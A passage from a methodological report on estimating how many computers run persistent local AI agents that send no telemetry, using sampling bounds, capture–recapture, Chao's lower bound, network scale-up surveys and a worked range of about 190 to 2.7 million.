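(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If researchers examine 2,000 random computers and find no hidden agents, the share of computers with hidden agents could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. Out of a billion computers, a round number for illustration, that would be 1.5 million.

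| Computers examined, none with a hidden agent | Upper limit | Agents in a billion computers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150,000 |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% | 15,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.00015% | 1,500 |

Researchers could get a tighter limit by sampling only computers with enough memory to run a useful model. If 50 million of the billion qualified, finding no agents on 2,000 of those would give an upper limit of 75,000 for that group. The researchers would need a separate estimate for agents that use smaller models on the remaining computers.

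These limits assume the researchers find every agent on the computers they examine. If they find only a share s, the upper limit becomes about 3 ÷ (n × s). With one scan per computer and the 38% detection rate for the intermittent agent, 2,000 computers would give a limit of about 0.4%, or 4 million in a billion. For agents in WSL 2, which Agent Detector never found, s is zero and the sample sets no limit. Researchers could measure s by placing harmless test agents on some of the computers and counting how many the detector finds.

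False positives make the count too high. Agent Detector flagged none of nine benign workloads, but the same formula gives an upper limit of 28% for its false positive rate on workloads like these. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1% of computers, a sample of 2,000 would produce about 20 false alarms, possibly more than the number of real agents. With the owners' permission, researchers could check each flagged computer and remove the mistakes, which an internet provider or a website usually can't do.

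### Who agrees to take part

Volunteer bias is harder to correct than detection errors. People who run models locally for privacy may be especially unlikely to let researchers inspect their computers. If owners of hidden agents were a tenth as likely to take part as everyone else, up to about 1.5% of all computers, or 15 million in a billion, could have one even if researchers found none among 2,000 volunteers. If none of these owners agreed to take part, a sample of any size would find nothing.

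Recruitment could also bias the count upward. A study that recruited people through forums about AI would attract many hobbyists and find far more agents than a random sample would. Researchers could partly correct for this by giving less weight to overrepresented groups, such as Linux users or owners of expensive graphics cards. But Linux users who volunteer may still differ from those who refuse, and weighting wouldn't correct for that difference.

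Researchers can partly test the sample against OpenClaw's records. In the invented sample of 50,000 computers, 40 sent update checks, which would mean about 800,000 installations in a billion home computers. If they all ran every day and OpenClaw's makers received 1.6 million checks a day from homes, the sample would contain only half as many of these owners as it should. Researchers could then double the estimate for installations that report themselves, but they still would not know how much to raise the estimate for hidden agents, whose owners might be even less willing to take part.

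## Comparing incomplete lists and asking people about others

Statisticians have long tried to count people who stay out of official records, such as drug users and the homeless. Two of their methods could cover some owners who would never let a researcher inspect their computers. Capture–recapture compares incomplete lists of owners, and network scale-up asks members of the public about people they know.

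### Two lists and their overlap

Capture–recapture began as a way to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch has marks. To count people, researchers use lists instead of catches.

Suppose researchers find 2,000 people who have described their persistent local agents on a discussion forum and 1,500 who have filed public bug reports about such agents, with 100 people on both lists. Their agents may still belong to the hidden population, because the owners, not the software, left these traces.

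Let n1 and n2 be the lengths of the lists, m the number of people on both, and N the number of all owners. If using the forum makes an owner neither more nor less likely to file a bug report, the bug reporters should make up the same share of the forum list as of all owners:

m ÷ n1 = n2 ÷ N, so N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Here the estimate is 2,000 × 1,500 ÷ 100 = 30,000 people. The lists contain 3,400 different people, so the other 26,600 are inferred from the 100 who appear on both. Chance alone makes the total uncertain by about 5,500 in either direction.

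*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions for using this formula. The lists must be independent, the matching must be accurate, everyone must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and the population must not change. The last condition was sure to hold in the French study because it counted people who had already died, but the population of agent owners changes. If a quarter of the owners quit between the two lists and as many new owners replaced them, the expected overlap would fall to 75 and the estimate would rise to 40,000.

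### Dependent lists and failed matches

The forum and the bug reports are probably not independent, since enthusiasts are more likely than other owners to appear in both. The next table uses invented numbers, with 10,000 enthusiasts among the 30,000 owners. The last column gives the average overlap if the lists are independent within each group.

| Group | Owners | Forum list | Bug reports | Both |
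|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 180 |
| Other owners | 20,000 | 500 | 300 | 7.5 |
| All | 30,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 187.5 |

The formula gives the right answer for each group, but for all owners together it gives 2,000 × 1,500 ÷ 187.5 = 16,000, little more than half the real number. Researchers who could tell enthusiasts from other owners could fix this by estimating each group separately. The French study did this when its two sources differed in, for example, the age of the dead or the region where they died.

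The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, or HRDAG (2015), which estimates unrecorded homicides, describes two causes of such positive dependence. Two lists may draw on some of the same data, or the organisations that compile them may have contacts in similar parts of society. Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. This would happen if one list came from a forum for Mac owners and the other from a forum for Linux users, because few people would be on both.

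With three or more lists, researchers can allow for some dependence between them. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* used three lists, one of people who had received a distinctive object and two of people who took part in interviews. Each of the three pairs of lists may or may not be dependent, which gives eight possible models. But if secrecy keeps the same people off all three lists, the estimate could still be too low.

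Failed matches push the estimate up. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, consider patient lists where wrong or mistyped details hide some matches. Agent owners may use different names on purpose. If researchers recognised only 40 of the 100 people on both lists, they would estimate 75,000 owners instead of 30,000. False matches, such as those between two strangers who share a username, push the estimate down. Both risks were present in *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of nine communities in Yemen, because many people there have the same names.

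These errors can also cancel out. In the example with enthusiasts, researchers who missed nearly half of the matches would find about 100 and estimate the total at 30,000, which would be correct only by accident.

### Chao's lower bound

Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, derived a minimum that does not require everyone to be equally easy to find. Suppose researchers take several samples and find S different people, of whom f1 appear exactly once and f2 exactly twice. Then

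N ≥ S + f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

The formula uses the people seen once or twice because they are the most like those never seen. If most people in the samples have turned up many times, there are probably few left to find.

Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give a derivation that also works for a small number of samples. Let T be the number of samples and p a person's chance of appearing in any one of them. Adding up over all people, the expected numbers seen never, once and twice are

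f0 = Σ (1 − p)^T

f1 = Σ T × p × (1 − p)^(T−1)

f2 = Σ [T(T − 1) ÷ 2] × p² × (1 − p)^(T−2)

A general rule about sums, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then gives

f0 × f2 ÷ [T(T − 1) ÷ 2] ≥ (f1 ÷ T)²

and therefore

f0 ≥ [(T − 1) ÷ T] × f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

The two sides are equal if everyone has the same p. The more p varies from person to person, the further the real number can exceed the minimum.

Suppose researchers read a forum in six separate months and find 1,000 owners, 600 of them in only one month and 200 in exactly two. The minimum number of unseen owners is 5/6 × 600² ÷ 400 = 750, for a total of 1,750. Without the factor of 5/6, the number unseen would be 900.

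With only two lists, the factor is a half. In the original forum and bug lists, 3,300 people appear once and 100 appear twice, which gives a minimum of 30,625. Leaving out the factor would nearly double this, to 57,850. Even with the factor, the minimum is slightly above the 30,000 from the two-list formula, because Chao's method assumes that a person is equally likely to appear in every list, and one of these lists is longer than the other.

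Chao also assumes that the population stays the same and that one sighting does not affect the next. She recommends at least five samples, and the method works best when each person's chance of appearing in any one of them is small. She tested it on populations of known size. In one experiment, biologists had put 135 wild rabbits in an enclosure and set traps for 18 nights. Chao's formula gave 134, while a standard method that assumed every rabbit was equally likely to be caught gave 96.

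Her results for the 420 taxis of Edinburgh were less consistent. Fourteen sets of sightings gave estimates between 253 and 691, with an average of about 399. Five estimates were above 420. The inequality holds for expected numbers, so an unlucky sample can produce a "minimum" well above the true number.

The minimum can also be far too low to be useful. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) warns of severe underestimates when some members of a population are much easier to find than others. Agent owners probably differ in this way, since some post every day and others have asked one question in a year.

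False single sightings can greatly inflate the estimate because the formula squares f1, the number seen once. An owner who opens a new account for every post looks like several owners seen once, and in scan data a home computer whose address changes looks like several computers. If such duplicates doubled f1 from 600 to 1,200 in the forum example, the estimated number of unseen owners would rise from 750 to 3,000. Real single sightings can also distort the estimate if being seen once changes what happens next, as when a warning about an exposed agent leads its owner to close the port. *singleRcapture* (2024) describes models for such populations.

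### Owners who can appear on no list

Suppose that, besides the 30,000 owners in the original example, another 70,000 never post about their agents or file bug reports. The two lists and their overlap of 100 stay the same. The formula still gives 30,000, although the real total is now 100,000, and it would give the same answer if there were seven million such owners.

Chao's method has the same limit. An owner whose p is zero adds one to f0 and nothing to f1 or f2, so the minimum remains correct but does not rise to include that owner. According to *singleRcapture*, the result is best understood as an estimate of the "observable" units.

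In practice, a very small chance of appearing on a list is almost as bad as none. If each of the 70,000 quiet owners had a one in 100,000 chance of appearing on each list, each list would include an average of 0.7 of them. More lists would help only if they came from places where these owners appear. A shop's records of graphics card sales might include many of them, but the shop would not know which of its customers run agents.

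Capture–recapture can therefore estimate how many owners are willing to leave some public trace. That group may include owners of hidden agents, but it leaves out the most private owners.

### Asking people whom they know

An owner who has never posted about an agent may still have mentioned it to a friend. Network scale-up uses this knowledge by asking people about others they know. *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2020) traces the method to the aftermath of the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, when researchers asked residents how many of the dead they had known.

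The method assumes that people's acquaintances are, on average, representative of the population. Bernard, Hallett and colleagues (2010), in *Counting hard-to-count populations*, give the basic formula:

size of group = people reported ÷ total acquaintances × population

Suppose 2,000 respondents know 300 people each, or 600,000 in all, and report 120 people who run a persistent local agent. That is 0.02% of their acquaintances, which scales to 50,000 people in a population of 250 million. Researchers who asked the same 2,000 respondents only about themselves would expect to find less than one such person. By the standard error formula in Laga and colleagues' review, chance alone makes the estimate of 50,000 uncertain by about 9,000 in either direction.

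Few people can say how many people they know, so researchers estimate the number from groups of known size. Bernard and colleagues give the example of an Egyptian who knows five men named Ahmed. Egypt has about 2 million Ahmeds in a population of about 90 million, so that person probably knows 5 ÷ 2,000,000 × 90,000,000 = 225 people. An estimate from one name would be unreliable, so they recommend asking about at least 20 groups. The survey also has to define "know". One American definition requires that the two people know each other, have been in contact in the past two years and could get in touch again.

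The basic formula assumes that respondents know everything relevant about their acquaintances. If they know of only one agent in four, the 120 reports stand for 480 owners, and the estimate rises to 200,000. Feehan and Salganik (2014), in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, show that two other things matter as well. Members of the group may have fewer acquaintances than other people, which makes them less likely to be reported, and some of the reports may be wrong. If the survey covers the whole population, then

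corrected size = basic estimate × c ÷ (a × d)

where c is the share of reports that are correct, a is the share of owners' acquaintances who know about the agent and would report it, and d is the owners' average number of acquaintances divided by everyone's average. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Correct reports (c) | Aware acquaintances (a) | Relative network size (d) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
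| 100% | 100% | 1 | 50,000 |
| 100% | 25% | 1 | 200,000 |
| 100% | 25% | 2/3 | 300,000 |
| 50% | 25% | 2/3 | 150,000 |
| 10% | 25% | 1 | 20,000 |

False reports matter most for rare groups. Suppose 6,000 of the 600,000 acquaintances, or 1%, chat with a model on their own computer but have no agent. If respondents mistook 2% of them for agent owners, that would add 120 false reports, as many as the total number of agent owners reported in the survey.

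To learn how many acquaintances know that a person belongs to a group, researchers have to ask the group's members. Salganik, Mello and colleagues did this in *The Game of Contacts* with 294 heavy drug users in Curitiba, Brazil. Each participant drew cards with first names and took a toy block for every person they knew by that name. They placed each block on a board to show whether that person used drugs and whether that person knew about the participant's drug use. The researchers estimated that 76% of acquaintances knew. The figure was 88% among those who used drugs themselves and considerably lower among the rest.

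A similar study could ask agent owners how many Daniels they know and how many of those Daniels know about the agent. The result would probably be far below 76%, because heavy drug use is hard to hide, while a program that sorts invoices in a spare room may never come up in conversation.

This study could also miss owners whom nobody can find. Suppose 150,000 owners have each told a third of their acquaintances and 50,000 have told no one. Asking people about their acquaintances would then give an uncorrected estimate of 50,000 owners. On average, a quarter of owners' acquaintances know, and dividing the estimate by a quarter gives the correct total of 200,000. But researchers who recruited owners through friends and forums might reach only the first group. They would measure a third instead of a quarter and get a total of 150,000, which leaves out the owners who had told no one.

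The choice of respondents also matters. Programmers tend to know other programmers, so a survey with too many of them would overestimate the number of agents. Laga and colleagues mention an estimate of HIV in the United States that was unusually high because the researchers had interviewed only people in Florida. *Comparing the Robustness of Simple Network Scale-Up Method (NSUM) Estimators* (2023) found that a less common but equally easy formula may have much smaller errors when such clustering exists.

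### How the method did in Curitiba

Salganik, Fazito and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Network Scale-up Estimates for Groups Most at Risk of HIV/AIDS*, compared the method with older ones in the same city. They asked 500 randomly chosen adults how many heavy drug users they knew, meaning people who had taken illegal drugs other than marijuana more than 25 times within six months. The respondents reported 3,075 such people among an estimated 92,003 acquaintances, or 3.3%. Corrections based on the sample of drug users raised the estimate to 6.3%.

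The older methods gave much lower figures. Surveys that asked people about their own drug use gave 0.3% in 2004 and 0.6% in 2010. A third method started from the 423 heavy users in a treatment programme. 3.7% of the sampled drug users were in that programme, which implied about 11,500 users in the city, or 0.6% of the population.

Nobody knows the true number, so we cannot tell from the study which method was wrong. People often deny their own drug use, which would make the survey estimates too low. The treatment figure works like capture–recapture and has the same weakness. Salganik and colleagues suspected that richer drug users avoided both the free programme and the study, whose payments were too small to attract them. That would create positive dependence and make the treatment figure too low. Some interviewers may also have shortened the question about drugs, which could have made the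 scale-up figure too high.

The researchers measured the method's error on 20 other groups whose sizes they knew, such as city employees and women who had recently given birth. Most estimates were reasonable, but the method tended to overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true size for only 25% of the groups.

Both results are discouraging for a count of local agents, which may be much rarer than any of those groups. If the methods disagreed by as much as they did in Curitiba, scale-up might give an estimate of 200,000 owners where other methods gave 20,000 to 40,000. But scale-up does not always give the higher figure. Bernard and colleagues report that in Ukraine it roughly agreed with older methods for people who inject drugs and gave lower figures for sex workers.

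### Questions that protect the person answering

Some survey methods let people report something without telling the interviewer directly. In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and the other sees the same four plus "I have an AI agent that runs on my own computer without me starting each task." Respondents say only how many of the statements are true for them. If the averages are 1.90 and 2.05, the difference of 0.15 means that about 15% of people have such an agent.

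Randomised response uses chance in a different way. Each respondent secretly rolls a die. On a one to four, they answer the question about the agent, and on a five or six they say whether their mother was born in the first three months of the year. The researchers see a "yes" or a "no" but not which question it answers. If h is the share with an agent and a quarter of mothers were born in those months, then

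share answering yes = (2/3 × h) + (1/3 × 1/4)

If 15% say yes, h is 10%.

Both methods add far too much random noise to find a rare group in the general public. With 2,000 respondents, the standard error of the list experiment would be about 4.5 percentage points if the answers in each group had a standard deviation of one statement. That is more than 200 times the 0.02% in the scale-up example. The standard error for randomised response would be about 0.9 points. These methods make more sense among people who already run local models, of whom a tenth or more might have an agent. A list experiment with 10,000 such people would have a standard error of about 2 points.

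Randomised response can also protect people who report on others. *Estimating the Sizes of Populations at High Risk for HIV* describes a survey that combined it with network scale-up and completed interviews with 96.4% of respondents. That rate shows that people will accept the procedure, but not whether they told the truth. Laga and colleagues note that the combination gives only the average number of people known, so it works only with the simplest scale-up formulas.

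Most agent owners have less to be ashamed of than the people these methods were designed for, and many would probably answer a direct question. The extra protection would matter most to someone who runs an agent on work files against an employer's rules, or uses one for something illegal. Other owners may object to the survey itself, because it could record their internet address or put them on a list. Rolling a die would not reassure them, but a paper form without a name might, especially if it came from a university or a forum they trusted. Technically skilled owners could also check for themselves that their answers revealed little. Neither method can reach someone who refuses all surveys, though a friend might still report that person in a scale-up survey.

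### A question that separates agents from chat

A scale-up survey has to keep people who chat with a local model apart from people who run a persistent agent. Asking about both, with the larger group first, gives respondents somewhere to put the chat users. The wording could be:

1. "Some people run an AI model on their own computer, so their questions do not go to a company such as OpenAI or Google. How many people do you know who do this?"
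2. "How many of those people use the model in a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as sorting files every night, without anyone starting each task? Please leave out people who only type questions and read the answers."
3. "For each person you counted in the second question, have you seen the program working, did the person tell you about it, or are you guessing?"

Researchers could leave out the guesses and see how much the estimate changed. Interviewers would have to read the second question in full, because a shortened version would lead people to count chat users again.

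A survey of people who run local models could ask: "In the past 30 days, has an AI program on a computer you control started a task by itself and then done something, such as changing a file or sending a message?" A follow-up would ask whether the model ran on the person's own computer, on a rented server or on a company's service, with "don't know" as an option. The survey should also ask for the program's name, so that researchers could remove automations with fixed steps, like many of those in Home Assistant. The answers would give a count of owners, so the survey would also need to ask how many such agents each person has.

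Researchers should first test the wording on people whose setups they have checked. If there are 50 chat users for every agent owner, as in the earlier example, a false "yes" from 0.5% of the chat users would inflate the estimated number of owners by a quarter. To rule out an error rate above 0.5% with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 600 chat users who all answered correctly.

Even a perfectly worded survey would not identify the hidden population, because owners can be wrong about what their software sends, as OpenClaw's `DO_NOT_TRACK` setting shows. The survey could estimate how many persistent agents use local inference, but researchers would have to inspect some of the computers to learn what share of those agents are silent.

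## Setting an upper limit and combining the evidence into a range

An analyst can try to set an upper limit on the number of hidden agents without inspecting a random sample of computers. Model downloads, suitable hardware and electricity give limits that are too high to be useful, or no limit at all. A more useful approach is to start with the number of people who run local models and estimate what share of them have a hidden agent.

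### Why downloads set no limit

OpenAI's Hugging Face page for its open-weight model *gpt-oss-120b* (2025) showed 3,626,226 downloads in a month in September 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also puts the figure at over three million a month. These counts don't establish that at most 3.6 million people began using the model that month.

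But the figure counts requests to a server. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, which by default are small settings files such as config.json. It also counts requests that ask about a file without fetching it, so a program can add to the total without downloading any parameters. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* notes that the site's public figures also count the same user repeatedly. If a company tests its software 200 times a day and each test requests the model again, that adds 6,000 downloads a month, so about 600 such companies could produce the whole 3.6 million.

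According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), bots, software tests and repeated requests inflate download counts, particularly for small models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automated tests download an old model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre's team had access to Hugging Face's internal records and counted at most one download per user per day. That removes most of the repetition, but a test system that runs every day would still add 30 downloads a month.

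Other errors make the count too low. A company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand of its own machines. A monthly figure also leaves out everyone who downloaded the model earlier and still uses it. Casper and colleagues note that a developer has no reliable way to recall existing copies.

Many people also download repackaged copies, which are counted separately. An early tally posted on Hugging Face listed 2.0 million downloads of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model in the same family, from OpenAI's own page and another 1.46 million from three repackaged versions. Counting only OpenAI's page would have missed 42% of these downloads. LM Studio's *gpt-oss-120b* (2025), a page in another program's model catalogue, showed two million downloads of the larger model. Hugging Face may have counted some of the same downloads, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

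A model's download count can therefore be far above or far below the number of computers that run it. Downloads are better evidence of trends. Lambert and Brand found that cumulative downloads of the models they track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, and that about three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Those models fit on ordinary computers, but automated requests also inflate their download counts the most.

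### How many computers could run an agent

Every local agent needs a computer with enough memory for its model, so the number of such computers really is an upper limit on the number with a hidden agent. By the formula given earlier, a model with 8 billion parameters needs

8 × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter

8 × 5 ÷ 8 = 5 GB at 5 bits per parameter

An agent also needs memory for the text it is working on, which is much longer than a chatbot's. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends room for at least 32,000 tokens for OpenClaw. A model built like Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, at 2 bytes each. That comes to 131,072 bytes per token, or about 4.3 GB for 32,768 tokens. This brings the total to 8.3 to 9.3 GB, slightly too much for a graphics card with 8 GB. Consistent with this, NVIDIA recommends models with 9 to 12 billion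 parameters for cards with 12 to 16 GB, and a model with only 4 billion for cards with 6 to 8 GB.

Valve, which owns the game store Steam, publishes a monthly survey of its customers' hardware. In July 2026, 51.42% of the computers surveyed had at least 10 GB of graphics memory, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). Another 25.32% had exactly 8 GB. Only 5.43% had 24 GB, the smallest size for which NVIDIA recommends a model with 27 billion parameters. The survey reports only percentages. If Steam's customers had, for illustration, 150 million computers, about 77 million could run the 8-billion-parameter model as an agent.

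Even the shares are uncertain. TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026) reports that the share of computers with 16 GB cards rose from 6.8% in August 2025 to nearly four times that in July 2026. Few hardware markets change that fast, and Lilly (2026), in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story*, suggests that the jump may be a data anomaly. PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026) reports that Valve had admitted earlier in the year that its software misreported the memory of some cards. Valve also changed the survey to record the graphics processor with the most memory when a computer has more than one. The problems may not be over, since Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, questions the November memory figures too.

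Steam's customers are also mostly gamers, so the survey misses most office computers and many Macs. A local model runs faster on a graphics card with enough memory, but it can run without one. Brethof AI's *Ollama CLI review* reports that when a model is too big for the card, Ollama splits it between the card and the main processor, which is slower. If slow agents count, hundreds of millions of computers could probably run one.

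Most of these computers have never run an agent, and some owners who try give up. In February 2026, a blogger found that every small local model he tried failed with OpenClaw, and he went back to models on companies' servers (cowley.tech, *OpenClaw*, 2026). Default settings may cause some of these failures. On graphics cards with less than 24 GB of memory, Ollama by default gives the model room for only 4,096 tokens, an eighth of NVIDIA's minimum for OpenClaw. Brethof AI found that Ollama cuts longer prompts and warns of this only in a log. An owner whose agent keeps losing its instructions this way could easily blame the model.

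Limiting the number of computers doesn't limit the number of agents, because one computer can run several. In oliverhitchings.pages.dev's *OpenClaw*, the owner of one Mac Mini describes running two agents and forty jobs on it with a single local model. A user quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of OpenClaw users, creates a separate virtual machine for each agent on a home server.

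### Why electricity use would not reveal them

A million agents that each drew 100 watts around the clock would need

1,000,000 × 100 watts = 100 megawatts

The United States uses an average of roughly 480 gigawatts of electricity. If all million agents were there, they would add about 0.02% to that demand, far less than a change in the weather. Even if analysts could detect an unexplained increase of 1%, they could rule out only totals above about 48 million.

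The 100-watt figure is also a rough assumption. *OpenClaw + Mac Mini*, a guide to running agents at home by a blogger named Marco, gives 20 to 40 watts for a Mac Mini and over 500 for a computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card. So 100 megawatts could supply up to five million Mac Minis or at most 200,000 of the larger machines. An agent that works in short bursts uses less power on average. The invoice agent, which works for two minutes every half hour, would average 33 watts on a machine that draws 500 watts while working, plus whatever the computer draws when idle.

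### Choosing what to estimate

Since these limits are so loose, the rest of the estimate has to come from what is known about people who run local models. An analyst first has to fix the unit, the date and the target. In this worked example, the unit is a computer with at least one hidden agent, so a Mac Mini with two such agents counts once. The date is July 9, 2026, when Ollama published a count of its users. The target covers the whole world, any agent framework and any program for running models.

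Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026), a funding announcement, reports that 8.9 million developers use Ollama. Open Source For You's *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools* (2026) describes these as monthly active developers and says the number has doubled since January. Ollama's announcement does not explain how the company counted them. People can use Ollama without an account, so the company may have counted installations or internet addresses. The estimate counts one computer per developer.

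Fixing the date matters because the number may be changing fast. *Ollama Series B*, a post on investor Tomasz Tunguz's site, reports growth of nearly a million users a week. At that rate, Ollama would have had about 30 million users by early December. But a doubling since January means average growth of only about 170,000 users a week, so either growth had recently sped up sharply or the post's figure describes an unusual period.

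The 8.9 million may include people who use only models on Ollama's own servers. The estimate assumes that 50% to 90% of users run a model on their own computer.

Ollama's count also leaves out people who use only other programs. *Has anyone replaced Claude/GPT with a local model for coding*, a tally of comments in an online discussion, found 19 people who used llama.cpp, 6 who used Ollama and 5 who used LM Studio. Ollama would account for a small minority of local use if these commenters were typical, but they probably were not, since several were advising others to leave Ollama for llama.cpp. The estimate assumes that the true number of computers with local models is between 1.2 and 3 times the number with Ollama.

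Together, these assumptions give between 5.3 million and 24 million computers with local models.

### Estimating the shares

The evidence for the remaining shares varies widely in quality. In the table below, "measured" means someone counted the quantity itself. "Borrowed" means someone counted something similar, for a different group or at another time. "Assumed" means the value is a judgement not based on a count.

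The next figure is the share of computers with an agent that uses the local model. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, found that 17% to 19% had used OpenClaw, depending on the figure used, and 6% had used Hermes Agent. If nobody used both, up to 25% had used one of them. This is a generous high value because some of these people tried the software once or used it with a provider's model. The low value of 1% is an assumption. Individual accounts don't narrow this range, since one person quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* moved everything to Ollama because provider charges were too high, while the cowley.tech blogger moved in the opposite direction.

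The low value for the share of these agents that are persistent is 37%, because 63% of respondents to the same Stack Overflow survey rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Most respondents used coding assistants, which a person normally starts for each task. People who set up OpenClaw are probably more likely to leave it running, so the high value is an assumed 90%. Our World in Data warns that respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey are not a random sample of developers, and the smaller April survey probably has the same weakness.

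Ollama's user count also allows a rough estimate of the exposure fraction, which scans alone could not provide. Censys found 21,100 exposed Ollama hosts on one day in September 2025, which is 0.24% of 8,900,000 users. The two counts are ten months apart, and Ollama probably had far fewer users in 2025, which would make the real fraction higher. Decoys among the hosts would make it lower. The estimate of hidden agents hardly depends on these errors, because 95% of the computers would be unexposed even if the real fraction were 5%.

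The share of agents that send no telemetry or update checks is the hardest to judge. OpenClaw checks for updates by default, so silent installations may be rare. But people who run models locally for privacy may often turn the checks off, and an agent that someone wrote at home may never have had any. The estimate uses a range of 1% to 50%.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama users | 8,900,000 | 8,900,000 | measured, by an unpublished method |
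| Run a model on their own computer | 50% | 90% | assumed |
| Adjustment for other programs | × 1.2 | × 3 | assumed |
| Have an agent that uses the local model | 1% | 25% | low assumed, high borrowed |
| Run it persistently | 37% | 90% | low borrowed, high assumed |
| Are not exposed | 95% | 99.8% | low assumed, high borrowed |
| Send no telemetry or update checks | 1% | 50% | assumed |
| Computers with a hidden agent | about 190 | about 2,700,000 | calculated |

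The low total is

8,900,000 × 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 190

and the high total is

8,900,000 × 0.9 × 3 × 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.998 × 0.5 ≈ 2,700,000

The high total is about 14,000 times the low one. A range this wide is almost useless for planning, but only one input was measured, so a much narrower range would need justification.

It is unlikely that every input is at its lowest or highest value at once. If the errors in the inputs are independent, some will partly cancel. An analyst can allow for this by taking the logarithm of high ÷ low for each input and combining the results as

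√(ln(h₁ ÷ l₁)² + ln(h₂ ÷ l₂)² + …)

This gives 5.26, whereas simply adding the logarithms gives 9.57, the logarithm of 14,000. The narrower range runs from about 1,600 to 310,000 and has the same midpoint on a logarithmic scale as the original range, about 22,500.

That calculation assumes independence, which is doubtful here. An analyst who underestimates how much local users care about privacy could set several of the shares too low. The calculation also assumes that values near the middle of each range are the most likely, and nothing in the evidence shows this. The full range of 190 to 2.7 million is safer to publish, perhaps with the narrower one beside it.

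### Which input widens the range most

Dividing each high value by its low value shows how much that input contributes to the width of the range.

| Input | High ÷ low |
|---|---|
| Send no telemetry or update checks | 50 |
| Have an agent that uses the local model | 25 |
| Adjustment for other programs | 2.5 |
| Run it persistently | 2.4 |
| Run a model on their own computer | 1.8 |
| Are not exposed | 1.05 |

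If researchers found that exactly 10% of these agents send no reports, the range would shrink to between about 1,900 and 540,000. Estimating this share would not take a huge study. If 40 out of 400 representative owners had silent agents, the 95% confidence interval would be about 7% to 13%, with the high value less than twice the low one instead of 50 times as high. The difficulty would be finding representative owners, as with any inspection of volunteers' computers.

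By contrast, a perfect measurement of the exposure fraction would narrow the range by only about 5%. More internet scans would therefore improve this estimate only slightly, even though their numbers look the most precise.

### Combining estimates without mixing them up

An analyst can combine two sets of evidence by keeping the higher floor and the lower ceiling, provided both give valid bounds for the same unit, date and target. Suppose the earlier example of 2,000 random computers with no hidden agents was from July 2026 and covered computers of every kind. Its ceiling of 1.5 million would narrow the range in the worked example to 190 to 1.5 million.

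Bounds in different units can seem to contradict each other even when both are right. In a company with 100 computers that can run a model, an investigator might find 120 agents. The floor of 120 is above the ceiling of 100 because the floor counts agents and the ceiling counts computers. Both would be correct if, for example, 20 of the computers had two agents each and the other 80 had one each.

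Combining bounds that count different things can be more misleading, because the mistake may not be obvious. The 63,070 exposed OpenClaw instances that CyberDesserts found in March do not justify raising the low end of the worked range from 190, because exposed agents are not hidden and most of these probably use models from providers. Similarly, the 77 million computers calculated from the Steam survey are not a worldwide upper limit, because they include only Steam's customers.

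Averaging estimates that count different things doesn't give a useful estimate of any of them. The average of 63,070 and the "almost half a million" instances in the VentureBeat interview is about 280,000, a count that neither search produced. If the broader search matched other programs by mistake, the smaller figure may be nearly right. If the narrower search missed many ports, the true number may be closer to the larger figure. An analyst should try to find out why the counts differ and, if that isn't possible, report both. Averaging makes sense for estimates that differ mainly by chance, such as those from two random samples of the same population.

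An analyst should also count a figure only once, even if other papers repeat it, as Li and colleagues do with the VentureBeat number.

### A template for reporting the range

A reader needs enough information to recalculate the range with different assumptions. For the worked estimate, a short report could look like this.

| Item | Worked estimate |
|---|---|
| Target | persistent agents worldwide that use local inference, are not exposed, and send no telemetry or update checks |
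| Unit | computers with at least one such agent |
| Date | July 9, 2026 |
| Range | about 190 to 2.7 million |
| Starting count | 8.9 million Ollama users, counted by Ollama with an unpublished method |
| Borrowed values | high value for having an agent; low value for persistence; high value for not being exposed |
| Assumed values | all the others |
| Widest input | share that send no reports, 1% to 50% |
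| Possible omissions | offline computers, which Ollama may be unable to count |
| Most useful next step | check for reports from a representative sample of local agents |

A one-sentence summary should keep the main assumption: "If between 1% and 50% of persistent local agents send no reports, and the other assumptions hold, between about 190 and 2.7 million computers had a hidden agent in July 2026." Shortening this to "up to 2.7 million hidden agents" would count agents instead of computers, drop the low end and make an assumed maximum sound like a finding.

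### Signs of a bad estimate

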